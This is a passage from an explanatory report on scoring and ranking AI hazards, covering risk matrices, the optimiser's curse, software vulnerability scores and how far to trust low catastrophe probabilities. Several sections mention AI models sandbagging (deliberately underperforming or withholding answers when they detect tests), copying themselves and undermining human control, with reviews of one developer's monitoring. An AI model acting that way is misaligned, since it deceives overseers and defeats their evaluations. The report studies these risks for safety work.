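Rozell prints the first product as 36, but 3 × 3 × 6 is 54. B's product is higher either way. A reader who sees only the labels would put A first and, if the danger is the product of the three factors, would prepare for the wrong agent. Rozell adds that no ranking by labels can avoid this problem if one label covers several values.

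The simplest check is to take hazards that are close together in the ranking and write a rough estimate of expected deaths, dollars lost per year, or another real quantity beside each score. Even an estimate spanning a factor of ten would have exposed the mistake about the plane.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

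Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proofs, plots likelihood against severity. Hazards with the same expected harm lie along a curve, because a lower likelihood can offset a higher severity. A risk matrix's cells have straight horizontal and vertical borders that can't follow this curve, so neighbouring cells contain overlapping ranges of risk.

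A small matrix shows what the 10% figure means. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5. A hazard is "high" if it is above 0.5 on both, "low" if it is below 0.5 on both and "medium" otherwise. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, random pairs fall into three groups:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Is the order right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One high, one low | 12.5% | Always |
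| One medium, one high or low | 50% | About nine times in ten |
| Same label | 37.5% | No order given |

Only the first group gives an order the team can rely on without further information. For instance, a hazard with likelihood 0.55 and severity 0.05 is rated "medium" with a risk of 0.03, while one with 0.45 on both is rated "low" even though its risk is 0.20.

This small matrix puts about 58% of all pairs in the right order and about 5% in the wrong order, and the rest are ties. Cox's figure is therefore not a 90% error rate, though it is easy to misread as one. If likelihood and severity were unrelated, a team using the matrix would mostly have trouble with ties, where it couldn't tell which risk was larger.

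### When the worst harms are the least likely

The results are much worse when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to fall as the other rises. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues set out the case, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. With a constant of 0.75 and the same small matrix, four hazards on the line would be:

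| Severity | Frequency | Label | Risk (severity × frequency) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every "medium" hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every "low" one, so the matrix wrongly orders every pair of hazards with different labels. Tossing a coin would order half of those pairs correctly on average.

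A negative correlation between likelihood and severity makes hazards harder to rank. When the two are unrelated, some hazards are high on both and others are low on both, and almost any method can tell them apart. But when the likelier hazards tend to be less severe, the team has to decide whether a large drop in likelihood outweighs a large rise in severity, and coarse levels leave out the information it needs to decide.

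Negative correlation between likelihood and severity is also common. Vatanpour and colleagues note that people work hardest to prevent the most serious harms, which makes those harms rarer. The three hazards in the register are an extreme case, since their severity ratings fall from 5 to 3 to 2 as their likelihood ratings rise from 2 to 4 to 5.

Vatanpour and colleagues used the blood infections to check whether the problem arises in practice. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Even so, the "medium" infections all had larger calculated risks than the "low" ones. The team found a reversal only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four imaginary infections. Two of these had risks of 0.21 and 0.5 and were rated "medium", while a real virus rated "low" had a risk of 3 when calculated directly and 10 on the fitted curve.

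Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect in these data. However, this was an easy test because only two of the 12 infections fell outside the "low" category, which left few chances for a reversal. Each frequency level also covered a factor of ten, which suits data that range from under one in a million to nearly one in one.

### Counting one danger twice

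Even well-chosen scales put risks in a misleading order if several factors measure the same thing. Krisper explains that two strongly correlated factors carry little more information than either one alone. Adding both to a score gives extra weight to whatever they share.

Autonomy, tool access and self-modification are likely to overlap in AI agents. Suppose a coding agent can write and run its own code without asking anyone. Under OWASP's AIVSS, an assessor could give it a full point for each of the three factors, since running code counts as both a powerful tool and self-modification. A customer-service assistant has none of these features, but it gets two points because it keeps memories between sessions and leaves no record of why it acts. Each system has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 that attackers are already exploiting, and neither has safeguards.

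| How the team counts the coding agent's features | Coding agent | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate factors | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Tools and self-modification as one factor | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All three as one factor | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The order of the risks depends on how many times the team counts the ability to run code. Multiplying the factors would increase the distortion, as it does in Murphy and Matthews's formula.

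Factors that tend to occur together can still be distinct. Autonomy and tools, for example, are often more dangerous in combination than separately, and a good score should reflect that. But the same fact shouldn't be used as evidence for two factors. A team can check for this double counting by asking which ratings would fall if it made a single change, such as removing the agent's ability to run code. If the ratings for tools and self-modification would both fall for that reason alone, the team should merge the two factors or count the fact towards only one.

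### Why the top score is usually too high

Chance alone can put the wrong hazard first. Suppose ten hazards all have a true value of 50 and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 40 and 60. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 65 because the top hazard is the one with the largest upward error. The top score would average about 58 with three hazards and 75 with a hundred.

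James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006, in a paper about choosing the option with the highest estimated value. Tim Nieman of the firm Geomatrix Consultants later alerted them to a mistake in their simulation. The revised figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show a larger and more persistent effect. Here they are for three hazards whose true values are evenly spaced, converted to a scoring error of 10 points:

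| Gap between true values | Chance that the top score belongs to the largest risk | Average overstatement of the top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 33% | 8.5 points |
| 10 points | 73% | 5.4 points |
| 20 points | 92% | 2.1 points |
| 30 points | 98% | 0.7 points |

In the original paper, the overstatement at a gap of 10 points was only 2.2. A ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy when the gaps between hazards are at least twice the typical scoring error, and much less trustworthy when the gaps are about as large as the error.

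The curse can also make safety work look more effective than it is. If another group rescored the top hazard from the first example, making its own errors, the score would fall on average from about 65 to about 50, even if nobody had done anything to reduce the hazard. A manager might credit the fall to a new safeguard.

The usual correction is to pull each score towards the average, and to pull uncertain scores further. Suppose true values average 50 and have a standard deviation of 10. If the scoring error is also 10, half of any gap between a score and the average is likely to be noise, so a hazard that scored 65 is corrected to 57.5. For a poorly understood hazard with a scoring error of 20, only a fifth of the gap should remain, so a score of 75 is corrected to 55, which ranks it below the first hazard.

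Correcting scores by pulling them towards an average changes the numbers but not their order if every score is equally uncertain. The correction can also understate a serious risk if the team picks the wrong average. For example, a new kind of catastrophe may be both poorly understood and enormous, so its score shouldn't be pulled towards the average for everyday software faults.

### How well scores predict attacks on software

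Software security is a rare field in which scores can be compared with later events. Organisations publish tens of thousands of newly found flaws each year, and security teams can see which ones attackers later exploit. The severity scores come from CVSS, the 0-to-10 system that AIVSS builds on. The main alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

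Researchers usually judge a scoring system by its coverage and efficiency. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, define coverage as the proportion of exploited flaws that a team prioritised, and efficiency as the proportion of prioritised flaws that attackers exploited. A team that prioritised every flaw would have perfect coverage but very low efficiency.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the systems on about 239,000 published flaws. The company helps develop EPSS, so it has an interest in the result. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a more independent test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. Then they checked which flaws the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws in the next 180 days.

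| Flaws | Rule | Share of flaws picked | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All published flaws | CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| All published flaws | Highest EPSS v4 scores | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| New flaws, March to December 2025 | Highest CVSS scores | 5% | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 0.26% |
| New flaws, March to December 2025 | Highest EPSS scores | 5% | 40% (16 of 40) | 0.83% |
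| New flaws, January to March 2026 | Highest CVSS scores | 5% | 36% (4 of 11) | 0.53% |
| New flaws, January to March 2026 | Highest EPSS scores | 5% | 27% (3 of 11) | 0.40% |

In the company's comparison, a team that picked half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the exploited ones. Choosing that half by CVSS severity would cover three-quarters, so severity helps predict future attacks, but not by much for the effort involved. Choosing by EPSS would reach the same coverage with about an eighth of the work.

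EPSS does less well in the independent test, probably because the test is harder. EPSS uses records of past attacks, and attackers are likely to exploit a flaw next month if they exploited it last month. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out every flaw that was already in the catalogue, so their test measured only how well the systems predict new targets. The efficiency figures are also lower because the catalogue is far smaller than the set of attacks that EPSS's developers observe.

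The 2025 results clearly favour EPSS, but the early 2026 results don't favour either system, because a difference of one means little with only 11 exploited flaws. Both systems missed 21 of the 40 exploited flaws in 2025 and 6 of the 11 in early 2026.

Range compression explains part of CVSS's poor result. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date. With other tie-breaking rules, CVSS would have caught 3 to 9 of the exploited flaws, still fewer than the 16 that EPSS caught. In early 2026 the range for CVSS was 1 to 5, so the tie-breaking rule alone could have determined which system caught more. A developer that sorts hazards by score should write down its tie-breaking rule, because that rule may determine which hazards get attention.

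*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of EPSS. Of the 1,226 catalogue flaws studied, only 19.9% had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more at any time before they were listed, and 22.4% had no earlier score. By contrast, in a set of 600 flaws from Microsoft, 12 of the 13 that were exploited had CVSS scores of at least 7 out of 10.

These findings are compatible with the better results for EPSS, because a flaw with a low probability can still rank high. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's study had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after the flaw was published, but ranked in the top 5% and later entered the catalogue. A team that acted only on scores above 0.5 would have missed it that week, but its score rose to 0.638 by the 30th day, before it was listed. CVSS gives high scores to most exploited flaws partly because it gives high scores to so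 many flaws. A team that asked for the top 20 of the 600 Microsoft flaws by CVSS would have received 198 because of ties.

EPSS has since improved. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025.

### What this means for harms that have never happened

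The software evidence is a reason not to use severity as a substitute for likelihood. It isn't a fair test of how well CVSS measures severity, which is what CVSS is for, because none of these studies measured how much harm the attacks did. A flaw that shut down a hospital counted the same as one that exposed a mailing list.

Developers of AI models can't use EPSS's method for their worst hazards. EPSS is trained on data from about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, and no comparable record exists of people using AI to build biological weapons. A developer can compare its ratings for damaged files or wrong medical facts with its own incident logs. A close match would show that its assessors can judge common failures, but not that they rated the risk of biological weapons correctly.

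Even a scoring system with plenty of data can underrate unusual attacks. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) compares scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network where a 2015 attack cut off up to 225,000 customers. EPSS gives flaws in substation equipment a very low probability of being exploited, because criminals find it hard to make money from them. Those probabilities may be accurate for most attackers in most months, but they are a poor guide to the risk from a hostile state that wants to cause a blackout.

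A likelihood rating also depends on the period it covers. Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probabilities into yearly ones by assuming that the chance stays constant from month to month. On that assumption, a flaw with a 3% chance of exploitation in a month has about a 31% chance over a year. Two assessors could rate the same hazard's likelihood very differently just because one was thinking about the next month and the other about the model's whole life.

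### The defence of risk matrices

People who defend matrices mostly accept these faults. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that most of them matter only when people use a matrix by itself. In Talbot's experience, a matrix helps keep a workshop on track and starts arguments that are sometimes more useful than the rating. It also matters little whether a risk is ranked third or fourth if everything in the top ten will get attention. Talbot helped to build a commercial risk-assessment tool that includes matrices, but Vatanpour and colleagues, who have no such product, similarly would keep matrices for starting a discussion of priorities but not for making the decision.

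Talbot also says that a matrix isn't meant for choosing how to spend resources, and Cox agrees that its categories can't support effective allocation. They disagree about whether organisations will respect that limit once they have a coloured chart with the biggest risks in red.

Talbot also argues, less convincingly, that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of risks. A team that writes each risk as a range, such as 10 to 100 expected deaths a year, can order any two risks whose ranges don't overlap, provided the ranges are right. Rozell and Krisper both prefer simple numerical estimates for this reason. Rozell would also choose plain expert judgment over a matrix, because people can see that the judgment is subjective.

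Better design can remove some errors. As Eight to Late explains, Cox proposed three rules for a matrix:

- every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one;
- a small change in likelihood or severity should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top;
- risks of equal size should get the same category as far as possible, at least at the two extremes.

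For a three-by-three matrix with three categories, only one layout obeys all three rules:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High likelihood | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium likelihood | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low likelihood | Low | Low | Low |

A team can quickly compare its own matrix with this one. If a "high" cell touches a "low" cell in the team's matrix, that matrix will sometimes put a smaller risk in the top category and a larger one in the bottom. The comparison matrix is awkward for AI developers, though, because it gives a low priority to every hazard in the lowest likelihood band, no matter how severe the harm would be.

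That consequence follows from scales that start at zero and rise in equal steps. Scales on which each level covers a factor of ten work better for hazards that differ greatly in size. Suppose a team uses such scales for both likelihood and severity and adds the two ratings. If the ratings are correct and the top level of each scale has an upper limit, a risk that scores at least two points higher than another is always larger. A risk that scores only one point higher may be smaller.

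No layout can fix inconsistent ratings. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey of 196 professional CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, in which different people gave the same flaw different ratings and the same person's ratings changed over time. Unclear definitions caused much of this inconsistency. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reports research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as zero. An assessor who does this won't distinguish a one in 50 chance of disaster from a one in 50,000 chance, even if the scale has separate levels for them.

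These studies examine how people rate risks, not whether using a matrix improves their decisions. When Cox reviewed the subject in 2008, little research had rigorously tested whether it does, although national and international standards had already encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices.

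## Keeping unlikely catastrophes on the list

Hazards that are very unlikely but extremely harmful are easy to overlook in a risk register. Their danger lies in the catastrophic tail, the part of a risk's probability that falls on the worst outcomes. Scoring can rank these hazards low, and a developer's rules about which risks to score can exclude them entirely.

### How multiplying ratings buries a rare disaster

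Suppose a team gives its five levels these meanings:

| Level | Likelihood (chance per year) | Severity (deaths) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 100 million |

The team multiplies the two ratings to get a score. Because the levels stand for real quantities, a reader can compare each score with the expected number of deaths:

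| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent and minor | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Occasional and serious | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Frequent and serious | 5 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Rare and catastrophic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |

The rare catastrophe has 100 times the expected deaths of the occasional hazard but a little over half its score. It has the same score as a hazard that kills one person every ten years on average.

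Range compression affects both scales here, in opposite directions. The occasional hazard is 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, but its likelihood rating is only three times as high, which overstates the catastrophe's relative risk by a factor of about 33. The catastrophe would kill 10,000 times as many people, but its severity rating is only five-thirds as high, which understates its relative risk by a factor of 6,000. Overall, the scores understate the catastrophe's risk relative to the occasional hazard by a factor of 180.

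The second effect tends to outweigh the first when a step up the severity scale represents a larger multiple than a step up the likelihood scale. Here, each severity step means 100 times as many deaths, while each likelihood step means 10 times the likelihood. The scales allow 100 pairs of ratings in which one hazard is more likely and the other is more severe. Multiplying the ratings puts 19 of those pairs in the wrong order, always by ranking the rarer, deadlier hazard too low. If each severity step meant only 10 times as many deaths, four pairs would be in the wrong order, with the rarer, deadlier hazard ranked too low in two and too high in the other two.

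A team with scales like these can correct the ranking by adding the likelihood rating to twice the severity rating. Severity counts double because one step of severity changes expected deaths as much as two steps of likelihood. Each point in the total then represents a tenfold difference in expected deaths. The catastrophe scores 11, the same as the frequent and serious hazard with equal expected deaths, and the occasional hazard scores 9.

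This works only if the ratings are right, and an assessor may give a likelihood rating of 1 to anything that seems remote. If the true chance were 1 in a billion, the catastrophe would cause an expected 0.1 deaths a year, and the corrected formula would rank it far too high.

### Rare hazards in NVIDIA's formula

NVIDIA's formula multiplies a frequency rating from 1 to 4 by two brackets, one for severity and one for observability. A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 16, and it reaches 16 only if it is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random. More ordinary hazards can match or beat that:

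| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low probability, worst rating on everything else | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |
| High probability, middle rating on everything else | 4 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 16 |
| Medium probability, random, otherwise middling | 3 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 18 |

The last of these could be a customer-service chatbot that occasionally gives people the wrong refund policy. The first could be a model that helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack. A pandemic would score even lower because it builds up over weeks, and the same very improbable hazard with a gradual onset would score 10.

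There are 81 ways to rate a hazard on the four factors other than frequency. For a high-probability hazard, 47 of them give a score above 16.

The frequency scale lowers the scores of rare hazards only modestly, since the most likely hazard gets just four times the rating of the least likely one. Rare hazards still rank below more common ones because the formula leaves out the number of people harmed, which is the main reason to worry about them.

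NVIDIA has a partial safeguard outside the formula. Simkin and colleagues would put any frontier model at level 5 at the preliminary stage, so it would go to an independent committee however unlikely the harm was. NVIDIA would also stress-test such models against "extreme but plausible scenarios" to look for hazards missing from its records of past incidents. A catastrophic hazard would therefore get attention at the start, but could still rank near the bottom when engineers compared detailed scores to choose what to fix.

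### Averages that hide the worst outcomes

Asking experts for probabilities instead of ratings avoids some of these problems, as long as readers look at the whole distribution. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest recent example for AI. Its experts came from 37 countries and answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had 34 to 163 raters.

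For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, so a catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In the one called "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further safeguards against AI risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in that scenario. These five had the highest average severity:

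| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The five risks have almost the same average severity, with a gap of 0.05 points between the highest and lowest on a scale of 1 to 5. But the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 1.7 times as likely as one from false information. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers release unsafe systems, ties for first on average severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe.

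The average hides the difference because it treats the steps between levels as equal. If an expert moves ten percentage points of probability from "negligible" to "minor", the mean rises by 0.1, although neither level involves any deaths. Moving ten points from "severe" to "catastrophic" also raises it by 0.1. If the severe outcome would kill 10,000 people and the catastrophic one 2 million, the second change adds 199,000 expected deaths.

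The chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the mean for finding tail risks, but it is also less certain. The confidence intervals for all five risks overlap. They also reflect only the variation among the experts who answered, and Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why the whole group could be wrong:

- The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.
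- Some volunteered for the study, and all rated their own fields, so they may have been unusually worried.
- They disagreed most about the worst outcomes. A mean of 21.5% could hide a split between people who said 2% and people who said 50%.
- Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, which Saeri and colleagues chose only as a reference point.
- The 18 risks overlap and probably depend on one another, so nobody can add up their probabilities to get the chance of at least one catastrophe.

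The definition of catastrophe matters most for anyone using these figures to set priorities. Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks were already doing more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even $100 billion of damage may not be comparable to a million deaths. An expert who gave false information a 13% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of money or social breakdown, while one who gave weapons 21% may have been thinking of deaths.

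Forecasting tournaments that asked only about far larger disasters produced much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for events that would kill around 800 million people. The definitions of catastrophe differ too much for these estimates to refute the Delphi figures. But even the lowest estimate implies about 80,000 expected deaths.

### Risks that never get a score

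A formula can rank only the hazards on the list, and developers' rules for adding hazards tend to exclude the ones people know least about.

In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, a risk could become a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it met criteria much like the Frontier Model Forum's and was measurable. Measurable meant that OpenAI could build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI put several other risks in a separate group for research. These included models acting autonomously over long periods, copying themselves, and hiding their abilities during tests (sandbagging).

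It makes sense to prefer measurable risks, because engineers can't act on a threshold that nobody can test, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed it. But a risk can be severe even if scientists don't yet know how to measure it. The clearest example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Sandbagging is hard to measure because it distorts test results, and if it happens, the results for the tracked risks may be wrong too.

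Cohere's 2025 framework excluded the risks of autonomous AI because Cohere considered the evidence for them immature. That is defensible for a company that sells fairly limited models to businesses, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because evidence about a new kind of catastrophe will be immature until someone studies it or it happens.

Most developers also lack a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Other industries could rely more on learning from accidents, but some harms from AI may be irreversible.

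The methods that developers might borrow from those industries share this weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers calculate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into smaller failures and estimating the probability of each. This assumes they can predict most of the ways the system might fail. A general-purpose AI model can fail in too many ways to predict, and in ways that hide the errors.

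Jackson and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to search for hazards systematically instead of starting from well-known scenarios. Assessors list the model's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then look at how these could combine to cause harm, working forwards from the model and backwards from the damage. They consider incompetence as well as competence, since a model that is bad at a task can also be dangerous. This won't find every hazard, but it could find some that aren't in any standard category.

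The scale can also exclude a risk. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm to AI systems that might be sentient, but none of their ten kinds of harm covered AI systems. The experts had to adapt the descriptions written for human rights, which they struggled to do, and their ratings were low. An ordinary risk register would have used those ratings to rank the risk. Saeri and colleagues instead left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

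### A national register that underrated a pandemic

Even when a hazard is on the list and has a reasonable likelihood rating, assessors can overlook its most extreme outcomes by rating a mild version of the event. The UK government's risk register is an unusually clear example because later events tested it.

The 2017 National Risk Register listed pandemic influenza separately from emerging infectious diseases. For influenza, it gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. For a new infectious disease, it described several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, then killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

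The estimate of 100 deaths had some basis. SARS, a related virus, killed about 800 people worldwide in 2003 before health authorities contained it. An outbreak like SARS might even have been the most likely form for a new disease to take. But a register with one severity rating for each hazard cannot also record a less likely form that is thousands of times worse.

On the scale at the start of this section, 100 deaths is a severity of 2, and 200,000 falls between 3 and 4. Suppose the UK's assessors had thought that a new disease had a 1 in 10 chance of arriving each year, and that 1 in 20 arrivals would kill 200,000 people and the rest would kill 100 each. The expected toll would have been about 1,010 deaths a year, 1,000 of them from the deadlier arrivals. A rating based on the typical arrival would have captured less than 1% of the risk.

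The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, but the register doesn't deserve all the blame. It ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks, and plans for influenza could have been more useful against other diseases than they were. One pandemic also can't prove that an earlier probability estimate was wrong, since unlikely events do happen.

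An AI developer makes the same choice when it rates a hazard such as "the coding agent damages files outside its task". The typical result is a lost afternoon of work, but in the worst case the agent might disable a hospital's systems. The team should either score the two cases as separate hazards or ask for a distribution over outcomes, as Saeri and colleagues did.

### How far to trust a low probability

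A developer may have examined a catastrophic hazard carefully and concluded that it is extremely unlikely. The next question is whether the conclusion itself could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

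P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The full probability is therefore about 1,000 times what the scientists calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

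The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating the chance that a risk argument is flawed by looking separately at its theory, the model built from that theory and the calculations. Suppose an AI developer says there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its system will help someone cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The theory is that novices can't make a dangerous virus without laboratory experience, however good the advice. The model is a set of test questions that stand in for real help,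 and the calculation is the grading of the answers. If the developer is 98% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the test and 99% sure of the grading, the chance that all three hold is 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 87%, which leaves a 13% chance that at least one is wrong.

If the pandemic would have a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, its overall probability is about 1 in 7,400. The expected toll rises from 1,000 deaths a year to about 13,600. On the scale from the first example, the likelihood rating rises from 1 to 2 and the score from 5 to 10, so the pandemic now ranks above the occasional hazard, which scored 9.

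This correction matters only when the estimated probability is very low and the stakes are high. If the developer had started with a 10% chance of harm, a possible flaw that added one in a million would barely change the estimate. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, whereas the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

When an estimate is already close to zero and the argument behind it is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument might overstate the risk just as easily as understate it.

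The debate over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Geneva, shows how extreme the mismatch can get. Some people feared that it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, or one in ten thousand trillion trillion trillion. The paper argues that anyone would be right to ignore a probability that small if it were reliable, but that the chance of an error in the estimate is far greater. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore gave the public very little information about the risk. This doesn't mean that the accelerator was dangerous, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

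A second argument for the developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 can help. If it is independent of the first and also has a 13% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1.6%, and the full probability falls to about 1 in 39,000. This calculation doesn't hold if the arguments share a weakness. For example, two sets of biology questions are not independent if the model can detect that both are tests and withhold correct answers.

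### What reviewers made of Anthropic's low ratings

Anthropic has published detailed arguments of this kind, and outside reviewers have checked some of them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues for a low rating on the grounds that the models probably can't do much in secret, severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The argument also depends on the claim that Anthropic's analysis of the possible threats is good enough.

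A chain like this can justify a lower probability than any of its claims could alone. If three barriers each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three will fail 1 time in 1,000. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a problem that defeats all three. The overall chance of failure is then about 5%, or 50 times higher. Anthropic lists problems that could affect several claims at once. For example, its models may be better at recognising tests than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as it trains larger ones.

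Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked.

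A rating that is low because the models are weak will become outdated as they improve, while one that is low because the safeguards are strong may last longer. A register that records only "low" leaves out this difference, which matters for setting priorities.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but they say Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

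METR has reached similar verdicts about another risk, that AI models will automate AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that this risk was "very low" for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR had much greater access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

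In both cases the reviewers broadly accepted the rating but doubted the argument for it. That should still worry a developer because, in Ord and colleagues' equation, a weak argument raises P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound. The true probability could therefore be well above the stated one, even if the stated one is the best guess.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for catching dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relied on the original rating during those months was relying on partly missing protection. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

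For loss of control, even the size of the possible error is hard to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. A developer that gives loss of control a likelihood score of 1 is therefore making a claim that researchers don't yet have a way to establish.

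### The objection from tiny probabilities

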